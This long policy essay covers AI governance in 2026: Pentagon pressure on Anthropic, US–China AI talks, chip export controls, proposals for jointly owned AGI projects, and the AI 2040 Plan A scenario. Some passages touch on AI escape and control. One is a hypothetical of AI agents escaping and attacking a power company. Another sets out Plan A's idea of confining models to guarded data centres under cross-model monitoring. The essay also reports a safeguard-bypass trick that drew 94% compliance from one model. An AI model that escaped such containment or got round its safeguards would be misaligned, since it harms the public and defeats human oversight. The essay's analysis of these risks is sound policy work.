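In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use those powers to make Anthropic let the military use Claude for any lawful purpose, or else to declare the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic insisted on keeping its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Amodei replied that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as essential to national security and the other treated Anthropic as a danger.

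The Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to accept defence orders and fill them before any others. It also lets him allocate materials, services and facilities. The Pentagon could therefore have had a strong case for priority access to the Claude models that Anthropic already sold. Wilfully disobeying a valid order is a crime punishable by up to a $10,000 fine and a year in prison, the same maximum penalties as under the Controlled Materials Plan.

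It is much less clear that the Pentagon could have ordered Anthropic to remove its restrictions or retrain the model. The government's rules for priority orders let a company reject an order for something it does not supply. The Act also bars companies from giving priority orders worse terms than comparable orders, which implies they may keep their usual terms. Anthropic could have argued that its usage limits were among those terms. The Pentagon would have replied that a supplier cannot choose which lawful missions its product serves.

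No court had to decide, because Hegseth carried out the other threat instead and declared Anthropic a supply chain risk.

Compulsion might suit pacing better than it suited the Pentagon's demand. A president could use the allocation power to reserve some chips or data centres for safety research, much as Nelson divided steel. Companies obeying separate government orders would not be making an agreement with each other, so they would have little need for section 708's defence. But the president can control a material's general distribution in the civilian market only after finding that it is scarce and critical to defence, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without seriously disrupting civilian supply. Chips might meet that test during a shortage. Ordering a company to stop research that uses chips it already owns would stretch a law written to get goods delivered, and a company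 that wanted to continue the research could challenge the order in court.

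## The United States and China and their record of cooperation on AI

Slowing AI for many years would require an agreement between the United States and China, where almost all the frontier companies are based. No binding agreement exists. By 5 December 2026 the two governments had reached two understandings about human control of weapons, barely begun a dialogue, and promised to warn each other of serious AI incidents.

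### The talks of 2023 and 2024

In November 2023 the United States and China signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries and the European Union recognised that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. Two weeks later President Biden and President Xi Jinping met in California and agreed to start government talks on AI.

American and Chinese officials held one round of talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese about American restrictions on their technology. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office.

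In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that people and not AI should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the first limit the two leaders had set on any use of AI. It required little change from either government, since neither was known to want a machine to make that decision, and it included no way to verify compliance. Verification would be harder than for a limit on missiles, because inspectors can count missiles but cannot see from the outside how much a commander's software decides.

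### China's world AI organisation

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told agencies to promote American AI abroad and counter Chinese influence in international bodies, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*. That month, China proposed its own international body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, according to Gokce (2026) in *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*.

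Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement a year later. *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, lists Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among them. Xi presented the organisation as an answer to the needs of poorer countries. It aims to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair", but none of the aims Xinhua reported would limit what a frontier company may train. The organisation may help its members get access to AI and will probably spread Chinese models and standards, but it cannot slow the race without the United States.

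### Three meetings in 2026

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, and AI was on the agenda each time.

| Meeting | What they agreed on AI | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | A formal dialogue between the governments | When it would start |
| Washington, September | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for AI incidents | Which incidents count, and what each side has to share |
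| Shenzhen, November | Human involvement in military decisions that use AI | What "involvement" means |

Economic officials discussed early warnings of AI threats in New York before the Washington summit, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House then announced the new dialogue would meet by November. The White House gave no starting date for the incident channel, according to the Greek site InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

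Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who handles the talks for the United States, described the plans in a November speech. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes him as expecting the two sides to share good practice for testing models before release. No reports of a separate session of the dialogue had appeared by early December.

The channel resembles the hotlines that Chatham House recommended, and it could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If Chinese AI agents escaped and attacked an American power company, for instance, Beijing could quickly deny ordering the attack, but Washington would still have to decide whether to believe it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* adds that leaders' support produces only "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can evaluate models, set thresholds and follow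 up. The United States is short of such agencies, since the Super Intelligence Force can only coordinate and advise.

The Shenzhen understanding is weaker still. Bessent announced it in a television interview, and VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that it appears in no written statement from the talks. He said AI should not act on its own in "major military actions" but did not say which actions are major. In Xinhua's account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi called only in general terms for AI to stay under human control.

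On that trip, Trump said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026), but he also rejected "any form of globalist regulation" (VOA). The leaders are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in the United States. Their trade truce expires in January (Africanews, *China pushes back against US plans for new tariffs*, 2026), so a quarrel over tariffs could easily interrupt the talks on AI.

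### How both governments answered the call to slow down

Bessent rejected a pause four days before Amodei's essay of 12 September. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, as quoted by the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank.

Trump replied to the essay on 14 September. Zee News' *Trump vs. Silicon Valley* reproduces his posts, in which he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also wrote "Don't kill the Golden Goose!" and described opposition to AI and data centres as a conspiracy that pleased only China.

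The Chinese foreign ministry answered the same day. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the governance of AI, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). He was objecting mainly to the call in Amodei's essay to keep advanced chips from China. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

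Chinese officials worry about AI. Chen Yixin, the head of the Ministry of State Security, warned that American models could find large numbers of software flaws and endanger China's infrastructure. But Chen fears AI in hostile hands, which is at least as much a reason to catch up as to slow down. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*.

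Bessent's prediction that China would not pause may be right, but it is untested because Washington has not offered a mutual pause. His argument is also hard to reconcile with ChinaTalk's estimate that Chinese developers would slow down somewhat if they had fewer American advances to copy.

### Why a government may refuse a deal that benefits it

Governments care about relative gains, meaning how much they gain compared with a rival, because a rival can turn its gains into military power. Suppose a safety agreement would add 10 points to American power and 20 to Chinese power. Suppose also that each government counts every point its rival gains as a loss of 0.6 points to itself. The agreement is then worth 10 − 0.6 × 20 = −2 to the United States, which refuses, although it would have been stronger in absolute terms. Other ways of dividing the same 30 points give different results:

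| Gain to US / China | Value to US | Value to China | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 20 | −2 | 14 | US refuses |
| 15 / 15 | 6 | 6 | Both accept |
| 20 / 10 | 14 | −2 | China refuses |

With a weight of 0.6, meaning that each government minds its rival's gain 60% as much as it values its own, both accept a deal only if the smaller gain is more than 60% of the larger one. If the weight rises to 1, each side rejects any deal the other wants.

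A shared danger can make the lopsided deal acceptable to the United States. If the agreement also spares each country an expected loss of 8 points from an AI disaster, its value to the United States becomes 18 − 0.6 × 28 = 1.2. Any expected loss above 5 points would make the value positive. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether leaders believe in the danger, because a president who calls it a hoax will put the expected loss near zero.

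### Being overtaken and being frozen behind

Any limit on AI also affects the leader and the follower differently. Suppose American models are six months ahead:

- If both countries stop training, the American lead lasts as long as the halt does, and China is frozen in second place.
- If both halve their speed, the difference in capability stays the same, but China needs twelve months to cover it instead of six.
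- If both accept a ceiling on capability, as OpenAI proposed for companies, the United States reaches it first and waits there while China catches up.

China has reason to resist the halt and the speed limit, while the United States has reason to resist the ceiling. Bessent told CNBC that the United States was ahead and "must stay ahead". One side would probably have to compensate the other, for example by giving it access to chips or sharing the benefits of its own models. Baruch and Gromyko did not settle a similar problem in 1946.

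### How large the American lead is

| Date in 2026 | Who made or reported the estimate | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| January | PolitiFact | A few months |
| May | Anthropic | At least several months |
| September | Trump | A year or more |
| November | Amodei | Rarely more than 6 to 12 months |

The January figure comes from experts Tuquero (2026) consulted for *Trump says the U.S. leads China ‘by a lot’ in AI*, published by the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Trump's figure comes from CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. ChinaTalk's estimate of six or seven months is closer to the lower figures, and Trump has an obvious reason to choose a high one. A single number also leaves out differences in price and across measures of capability, since KPBS notes that some Chinese models are as capable as American ones by some measures and often cheaper.

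Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes the fullest case for widening the gap between the two countries. The company thinks tighter chip controls and a crackdown on copying could together secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Its greatest fear is that authoritarian governments will use AI for repression and no longer need large numbers of willing people to carry it out.

Anthropic also argues that a close race would make companies on both sides skip safety tests. It points out that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. When American government testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

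Anthropic supports safety talks with Chinese experts, but expects them to go best when the United States is far ahead. The history of the atomic bomb is evidence against this expectation, since the American monopoly in 1946 did not bring the Soviet Union to an agreement.

The model by Armstrong and colleagues gives more support to the argument about safety tests. But Anthropic could not use a two-year lead over China to slow down if OpenAI and Google kept going, so the extra time would be of little use without a domestic agreement. Anthropic would also benefit commercially from restrictions on its Chinese competitors, although that does not make its fears about repression wrong.

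### Chips as leverage and as a grievance

The United States restricts sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that the Chinese company Huawei will produce only 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. According to another study Anthropic cites, the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if Washington tightened the controls.

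Washington could in principle offer China more chips in return for inspections or a limit on training, much as Britain's spare ships gave it influence in 1918. The offer would be most valuable while China cannot make good chips. Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But he also said that Chinese buyers had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the best chip they can buy under licence, because China is trying to build its own supply. If he is right, permission to buy more H200s would be a weak inducement.

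People disagree about whether the controls push China towards independence in chips. Anthropic says they do not, because Beijing began its large chip programmes years before the controls. That explains why China would want its own chips anyway, but the threat to its supply still gives it a strong reason to develop them faster.

The controls also damage trust. In January 2025 Guo accused the United States of using them to "maliciously suppress China", according to Global Times' *AI is humanity’s common asset* (2025). On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened the controls again and extended them to overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power.

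In September three US security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. China's commerce ministry called the charge groundless, said that many AI companies use the technique, and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly.

Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, quoted by KPBS, asks what cooperation on frontier safety could look like while Washington also restricts China's access to frontier compute. One answer is for Washington to ease the controls if China accepts checks. Washington would have to be willing to give up part of its lead, which neither Bessent nor Anthropic proposes. If the controls are meant to keep China permanently behind, Washington cannot also offer to ease them in exchange for checks.

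### One technology for soldiers and civilians

A treaty that covered only military AI would be easier to accept, but it would be hard to write because the same models have both civilian and military uses. Anthropic reports that its Mythos Preview model helped Firefox's developers fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025, and attackers can use the same capability to find bugs to exploit. Anthropic also reports that the Chinese military already uses commercial DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. The Pentagon announced plans in September for an Autonomous Warfare Command.

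Inspecting a civilian data centre could reveal military work, so each government could plausibly refuse inspectors. Lilienthal's consultants had the same difficulty with reactors, but reactors produce material that inspectors can weigh.

Even a promise to keep people involved in military decisions may mean little in practice, because an officer who has ten seconds to approve a target isn't really making the decision. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions must be left to people.

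### Safety research that rivals could share

Cooperating on AI safety can indirectly help a rival improve its models. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) gives two examples. A test of whether a model can carry out cyberattacks could also be used to train a model to carry them out. Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs. Such designs would be especially useful to developers short of chips.

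*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall et al., 2025) describes how joint work can advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information, or give a partner an opportunity to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software. Because these risks vary by subject, Bucknall and colleagues argue that governments should judge each area separately instead of accepting or rejecting cooperation as a whole.

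Some researchers consider verification and shared protocols the most suitable areas for the two countries to work on together. Tools for checking how someone uses a data centre do little to make a model more capable. Both sides have to trust these tools, and a government is more likely to trust a tool whose design its own engineers helped to examine. Protocols, such as a common procedure for reporting an accident, reveal little about how a company builds its models. A shared laboratory, which some people propose, would run all the risks of cooperation, including making a rival's models more capable and revealing how companies build their own.

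Threats from terrorists and criminals are another promising subject. Before the May summit, American officials named "security and threats from nonstate actors" as a topic, according to Hass and Chan of the Brookings Institution. Relative gains matter less here, because stopping a terrorist from making a virus gives neither government much advantage over the other. Officials would still need to share warnings without revealing how to make the virus.

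The Center for American Progress proposes that the two governments define in advance what kind of threat from frontier AI would make them slow down. This would require no concession now, and it would give the incident channel a purpose beyond reporting incidents. Society Speaks' *Contingency Frameworks for Future U.S.-China Cooperation on AI Assurance and Security* (2026) summarises a RAND planning framework with a similar premise, that the United States benefits from keeping the option of future cooperation open even if it does not want to cooperate yet. Such plans would save time after a frightening incident, when leaders might suddenly want an agreement but have nobody ready to carry it out.

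### What other countries can do

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created two bodies on AI, neither of which can give orders to governments or companies. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts who serve as individuals and write an annual summary of the evidence on AI's risks and benefits. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments whose first two sessions are planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

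The panel could still do part of what the Allied shipping committees did by giving governments a common set of facts to argue from. But unlike the shipping officials, it has to rely largely on what AI companies choose to publish, and the most dangerous capabilities may be in models that nobody outside the companies has seen.

The United States and China disagree about the UN's role in governing AI. China wants the UN to be the main channel, Guo said in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), although he also welcomed direct talks with Washington. In February 2026, the United States voted against appointing the panel's members. Werbach, in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (2025), expects China's influence in international organisations to grow as the United States pulls back, but warns that the organisations themselves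 may matter less.

The UN's secretary-general, António Guterres, said at the launch of China's organisation that "every nation needs a seat at the table". Some countries have leverage they could use to seek one. The supply of advanced chips depends on Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea, which produces much of the memory. American export controls work only as long as these countries take part, so they could ask Washington for a say in how it uses the controls, including what China would have to do to get them lifted. Britain had similar leverage after 1945 because of its claim on the Congo's uranium.

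## Proposals for one jointly owned international AI project

Some writers propose a joint project, meaning one AI development effort that several states own and govern. It would replace the race with a single developer that no one government owns, and would give the countries in the chip supply chain much more than a say in American export controls.

### The Multinational AGI Consortium

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a very strict version, in which the consortium would be the only body in the world allowed to build advanced AI. Member states would ban all other training runs above a set amount of compute and make cloud providers enforce the ban. The suggested limit was 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a twentieth of what GPT-4 had taken, so training another model of that size outside the consortium would have been illegal. Any run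 above the limit would be a violation in itself, as an unauthorised uranium mine would have been under the Acheson-Lilienthal plan of 1946.

The consortium would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4 and try to make them provably safe before slowly building stronger ones. If it could not prove a design safe, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Its staff would work in separate groups at a site cut off from the internet, perhaps in Singapore, and could go to prison for leaking secrets. All members would share the benefits. Scientific discoveries such as new medicines would be shared first, because knowledge costs almost nothing to pass on.

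Hausenloy and colleagues leave aside whether governments would agree to the ban and what laws would enforce it. They also give no voting rules and do not explain how members would settle a disagreement about when a model was safe enough to make more capable.

### Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI"

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) is far more specific, though it warns that many of its details are probably wrong. It models the project on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites.

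The project would have nine founding members. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence with each other, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany supply essential parts of the chip industry. Taiwan would not be a founder despite its advanced chip factories, because its absence might make China more willing to join. Both could buy in later as ordinary members. Ownership would look like this:

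| Owner | Share |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The eight other founders together | 15% |
| All countries in good standing | 10% |
| Later buyers, including countries and companies | 23% |

A country stays in good standing if it does not attack members and does not train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations without permission. In return, it gets a share of the profits, cheap access to some of the project's models, and a promise that members will not use AI to violate its sovereignty. Members would cut other countries off from all trade related to AI.

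The project would hire one or more existing companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times as large as those they would otherwise carry out. This would bring AGI sooner, which Forethought accepts because a project far ahead of everyone else could stop at dangerous moments without losing its lead. But each member would also be an investor, and a pause would delay its returns.

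### How the votes would work out

Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of the nine). These decisions include choosing the company, setting limits on the AI's goals, deploying a model, releasing its weights and amending the treaty. Starting a training run is not on the list, so the United States could presumably order one alone, within a safety policy passed with two thirds of the votes.

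Suppose the members vote on deploying a new model. Countries have bought the whole 23%, and the eight smaller founders hold equal shares of about 1.9%.

| Who votes yes | Votes | Founders | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 52% | 1 | Fails |
| United States and five other founders | 61.4% | 6 | Fails |
| The same six and countries with another 6% | 67.4% | 6 | Passes |
| All nine founders | 67% | 9 | Passes |
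| Everyone except the United States | 48% | 8 | Fails |

The United States alone can block a major decision, and so can any four of the other founders together. If the founders agree, they can outvote the rest of the world by a third of a percentage point.

The allies' protection is weaker if companies buy the shares, because company shares carry no votes. If companies bought the whole 23% and only voting shares counted, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, or 67.5% of the vote, which is enough for a two-thirds majority by itself. Only the rule about six founders would then restrain it, and the draft treaty in Forethought's appendix omits that rule.

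### Split weights and kill switches

Voting rights would mean little if the United States could take over the data centres once the project had built AGI, so half of the project's compute would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. Forethought adds two technical protections.

The first is to encrypt the model's weights so that unlocking them requires six of the nine founders. One way to do this is Shamir's secret sharing, which hides the key as a point on a curve and gives each founder a different point. If two founders were enough, the curve would be a straight line, because two points determine a line, while a single point is compatible with every possible key. Requiring six founders takes a more complicated curve that needs at least six points to determine it.

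Encryption works well for stored weights, but chips have to decrypt a model to run it, and whoever controls the building might copy it then. Some chips have protected areas that could prevent this, but Brundage notes in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* that a full-size model does not fit inside them.

The second protection is a kill switch in the data centres that the leaders of all nine founders could access. If each could use it alone, one nervous government could stop the whole project. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes a version that avoids this, in which each country regularly sends the data centres a signed message and the data centres keep running as long as enough messages arrive. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, six countries would have to withhold theirs to cause a shutdown.

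Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* acknowledges in a footnote that the United States might refuse any such switch. The fallback is for each founder to own some of the chips and be able to destroy only those. Either way, the switches would have to withstand tampering by American engineers, who would have physical access to them.

### How Intelsat worked

In April 1961, two days after the Soviet Union put the first man in space, President Kennedy asked his aides how to win the space race. Their suggestions included a Moon landing and a global satellite system. The United States was well ahead in communications satellites and could have built the system alone. But Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the US government wanted to win over poorer countries before the Soviet Union did, and a system imposed by one country would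 have undermined that. The government also wanted to prevent a monopoly by the telephone company AT&T, which planned to serve mainly rich countries.

Congress created a private company, COMSAT, in 1962 to work with other countries on a global communications satellite system. Two years later, the United States and its allies signed an interim agreement. Each member's votes matched its share of the costs, which was based on its expected use of the system. The annex to the *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1966) lists shares of 61% for the United States, 8.4% for Britain, and 6.1% each for France and West Germany. Countries that joined later could hold at most 17% between them, so the American share could not fall below 50.6%. COMSAT managed the system and hired the manufacturers.

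On fourteen listed matters, including budgets and the type of satellite, the United States needed another 12.5 points from other members. Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5, so the United States at first needed a European vote too. After 60 days without agreement, the requirement on some of these matters fell to exactly 8.5. On those matters, European governments could delay a decision but not block it if the other three countries sided with the United States. In practice, members took most decisions unanimously.

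The Europeans had considered threatening to build a rival system, but they lacked the technology and had no rocket that could launch such satellites until Ariane in 1979. Membership gave them satellite service, a return on their money, free use of inventions from the joint work and some say in how the system ran. They also accepted American control because it was temporary. The interim agreement required a conference on permanent rules, and everyone expected Europe to be stronger by then.

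The permanent agreement took effect in February 1973, and the Americans lost much of their control. The board had about twenty members, and none could cast more than 40% of the votes. The *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1981) also let the board overrule any three members, however many votes they held, so the United States needed three allies to block a decision. In a separate assembly, each country had one vote. COMSAT served as manager until 1979.

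Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered the world by 1969, in time to broadcast the Moon landing. A Soviet rival, Intersputnik, stayed small. Regional satellites and fibre-optic cables later took much of the business, and the end of the Cold War removed Washington's original motive. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

### Whether the same conditions hold for AI

America's allies have more to offer now than in 1964, when the United States needed them to host ground stations and agree on radio frequencies but did not need their technology. The United States cannot currently build frontier AI without Taiwanese chips and Dutch machines. Forethought points out that this should get the allies better terms, although it could also slow the bargaining.

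Most of the other conditions are less favorable for an AI project than they were for Intelsat. The American government controlled the rockets, so it could keep AT&T out of the business, and in 1965 it banned American launches of communications satellites outside Intelsat. Private companies, by contrast, own most AI chips. AI also requires far more money: the estimated cost in Intelsat's interim agreement was $200 million, roughly $2 billion in today's money, while Forethought expects the largest single training run to cost $1 trillion by 2030.

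The Soviet Union was well behind in communications satellites and made few long-distance calls abroad, so it had little use for a global system. But China is months behind in AI and wants it badly. Armed forces also built their own satellite systems, so sharing the commercial one gave away few military secrets, whereas the same AI model can serve both a bank and an army.

The biggest difference is that the American lead over Europe was set to shrink in 1964, whereas a lead in AI could grow if AI speeds up its own development. By the time the members met to write permanent rules, the United States might no longer need them. Forethought's draft treaty postpones those rules until as late as five years after AGI, or 2045 if that comes first. Junior partners would then have very little to bargain with, like Britain after it relied on Roosevelt's promise of postwar atomic cooperation. They would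 do better to insist on the permanent terms at the start.

### Four other ways to divide ownership and control

| Proposal | Who owns the AI | Who decides | Who has no say |
|---|---|---|---|
| "CERN for AI" | Countries and companies together, in a form still open | More people for riskier decisions | At first, countries outside the starting coalition |
| Joint US–China laboratory | The two countries | Still open | Every other country |
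| Open global investment | Shareholders around the world | Company boards, under the host country's laws | People with no money to invest |
| International compute organisation | Existing companies | An independent authority | Countries that stay outside |

Brundage wants a civilian AI project similar to CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that a group of mostly European countries runs together. A growing coalition of countries and companies would first build secure chips and data centres. Its members would then work together on safety, test each other's models and agree on how much risk to accept. They would pool their compute and methods to build AI far beyond human ability only after these steps, and would finally distribute weaker versions around the world.

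The order makes sense because pooling methods before the project was secure would make them easier to steal. But companies would keep competing during the first two stages, so those stages would not slow the race. Brundage also leaves open who would sell the results and whether to allow military work. He suggests giving some decisions to randomly chosen people, who would have no company's or government's interests to protect.

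*The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) argues that if the United States and China always shared their best models, which cost almost nothing to copy, neither could gain a decisive lead. But each would suspect the other of hiding a better model, so the paper proposes a joint laboratory good enough that no secret project could beat it. The laboratory might be a merger of two companies, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. It would train one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version.

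The two countries would also split the compute for running models about equally, since a model is of little use without chips. Persuading the US government to agree would be very hard. If the United States had eleven times as much compute as China, as one study projects under tighter export controls, it would have to give up five elevenths of its compute. The laboratory would also have to stay ahead of every company outside it, including Google and Anthropic. It might prevent one country from dominating the other, but it would do so by having both develop AI as fast as possible.

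Under Bostrom's open global investment model, one or more ordinary companies build AGI, and people and governments everywhere can buy shares. The host government regulates the companies but promises not to seize them. Wealthy and powerful people in many countries would own part of the project, so they would have a reason to protect it. The model needs no treaty and is close to the present situation, since investors in many countries can already buy shares in Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company.

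Bostrom argues that worldwide share ownership is fairer than a national project, using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. World share ownership scores about 0.90 to 0.92. An American project owned equally by all Americans would score 0.96, because about 96% of the world's people would own nothing. The gap is small, and owning shares is not the same as having control. In one of his illustrations, some shares carry 1,000 votes and the rest carry one. If the 1,000-vote shares made up 1% of all shares, their holders would have 91% of the votes.

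An international compute organisation with rules based on those of the European Coal and Steel Community would leave AI companies in private hands. Countries would pool only the power to regulate the companies' compute. An authority independent of national governments could inspect data centres, fine companies and review plans for large new data centres. Of the four proposals, this one most resembles the wartime boards because it would control a scarce input without merging the developers. It would also be the easiest to dissolve, but national governments could block a cap on compute, as they blocked the Community's attempt to limit coal production.

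### Whether a joint monopoly would be safer

A joint project with a monopoly on AGI would itself be so far ahead that no outsider could check it. Brundage replies that keeping the technology in one place does not require giving one group all the power over it. Forethought argues that a coalition of democracies is less likely to become a dictatorship than a single democracy, because each member fears the others and will demand safeguards.

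That protects the founders more than anyone else. Forethought would divide half of the reserved 10% equally among qualifying countries and half by population. If every country qualified, India, with nearly a fifth of the world's people, would get slightly less than 1%. New Zealand, a founder with about five million people, would have twice India's share if the smaller founders held equal shares. Only countries with more than 1% of the investment would sit on the board, so India would have to buy a larger share to get a seat.

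The monopoly would also expose everyone to one team's mistakes, but a simple calculation still favours a single project. If four competing developers each had an independent 5% chance of causing a global disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be 18.5%. A single project would have to be nearly four times as dangerous as each competitor to carry the same risk. It might become more dangerous, though, if no other laboratory could check its work. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that separate research groups would probably make faster progress on safety, and suggest a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories as an alternative to one site.

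Theft is harder to guard against. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* notes that no AI company had reached the third of RAND's five security levels, which is meant to stop criminal groups and disloyal employees. A joint project's staff would come from many countries, giving spies more ways in. The same paper proposes starting an American-led allied project with a pilot and investing more only as results come in. This would reveal poor security or management before the project held anything irreplaceable.

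### Why the leader might refuse and rivals might resist

The United States may see little reason to share what its companies can build alone. Forethought answers that partners would share the cost, provide researchers and guarantee the supply of chips. The eight smaller founders would contribute $150 billion to a $1 trillion project. They could also threaten to withhold chipmaking machines, close their markets or build a competitor, as European countries did when they created Airbus to compete with Boeing. These threats would be more credible if the allies formed a coalition before approaching Washington.

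Forethought adds that the allies would not need to make very strong threats, because the United States would keep control of most decisions. This is also the plan's main weakness, since each concession that makes it more acceptable to the United States also weakens it as a check on American power. Trump's rejection of global regulation suggests that the United States would currently reject even these terms. Forethought thinks an agreement is more likely if American leaders come to expect a sudden acceleration in AI, but that they probably won't. The plan's author has also become less sure that an international project is desirable, partly because ordinary commercial incentives might be enough to make AI safe.

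China would have even less reason to accept. It could buy at most 23% of the project and receive about 1% from the reserved shares, too little to block anything the founders agreed on. In exchange, it would have to stop training its own frontier models. If it refused, it would lose access to AI trade while its main rival led a project to build superintelligence, a threat that might provoke sabotage. Bostrom would let each rival buy up to perhaps 20% of the leading company, but he admits that this would not currently persuade them to abandon their own efforts.

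Bostrom also points out that founding a joint project does not stop anyone else from building AI. To prevent that, every capable country would have to agree to give up its own projects and keep private companies from continuing theirs. Such an agreement would remove much of the danger no matter who owned the joint project, so governments might not need one at all.

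## The Plan A proposal for a verified agreement between the United States and China

*AI 2040: Plan A*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, is the most detailed plan for ending the race to superintelligence through an agreement rather than a joint project. It presents a long year-by-year scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow down and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

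The group offers Plan A as a recommendation, not a forecast. In the story, American leaders choose well, while other governments follow their own interests and cheat when it benefits them, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a guide by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the plan. AI dominates the 2028 presidential election. Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* lists the winner's other options: sabotage foreign projects (Plan B), use the American lead to allow some extra caution (Plan C), race ahead (Plan D) or shut down frontier research (Plan S).

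### Two pauses on the way to 2040

| Stage | When | What happens | What has to happen before the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | 2029 | Countries declare their AI chips and data centres | Each side knows where almost all the chips are |
| First pause | About six months in 2029 | Companies run existing models but train no new ones | Governments agree on common rules |
| Open research | Early 2030s | Training resumes under a capability ceiling that both countries raise together | Models match the best human experts |
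| Second pause | Mid-2030s | Models at that level work on alignment | Governments are very sure that the models are aligned |
| Handover | Around 2040 | AI gets the final say over things like nuclear weapons, and superintelligence follows | |

Safety during the second pause would depend mainly on keeping the models in guarded data centres that they could not leave even if they tried. Models from other companies and countries would monitor them, and people would investigate anything suspicious. Plan A treats such measures as unlikely to hold a superintelligence, which is why the pause comes first.

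The handover is the most speculative stage. People would still make everyday policy, but an AI in charge of the missiles would refuse to launch them for someone attempting a coup. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a sympathetic review, notes that the proposal seems carefully worded to avoid calling the handover wise. The second pause can go on indefinitely if nobody has solved alignment by 2040, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, head of the AI Futures Project.

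### Sharing research without merging the companies

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek would stay separate and keep selling AI. To stop any of them from pulling ahead, Plan A would make them publish nearly all their algorithms, code and experiments. *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, a supplement by the same group, calls this total research transparency. Companies would withhold only their model weights, much of their training data and a few other details. Anyone could buy computing time inside the research data centres and experiment on unfinished models, with the same access as the companies' own researchers.

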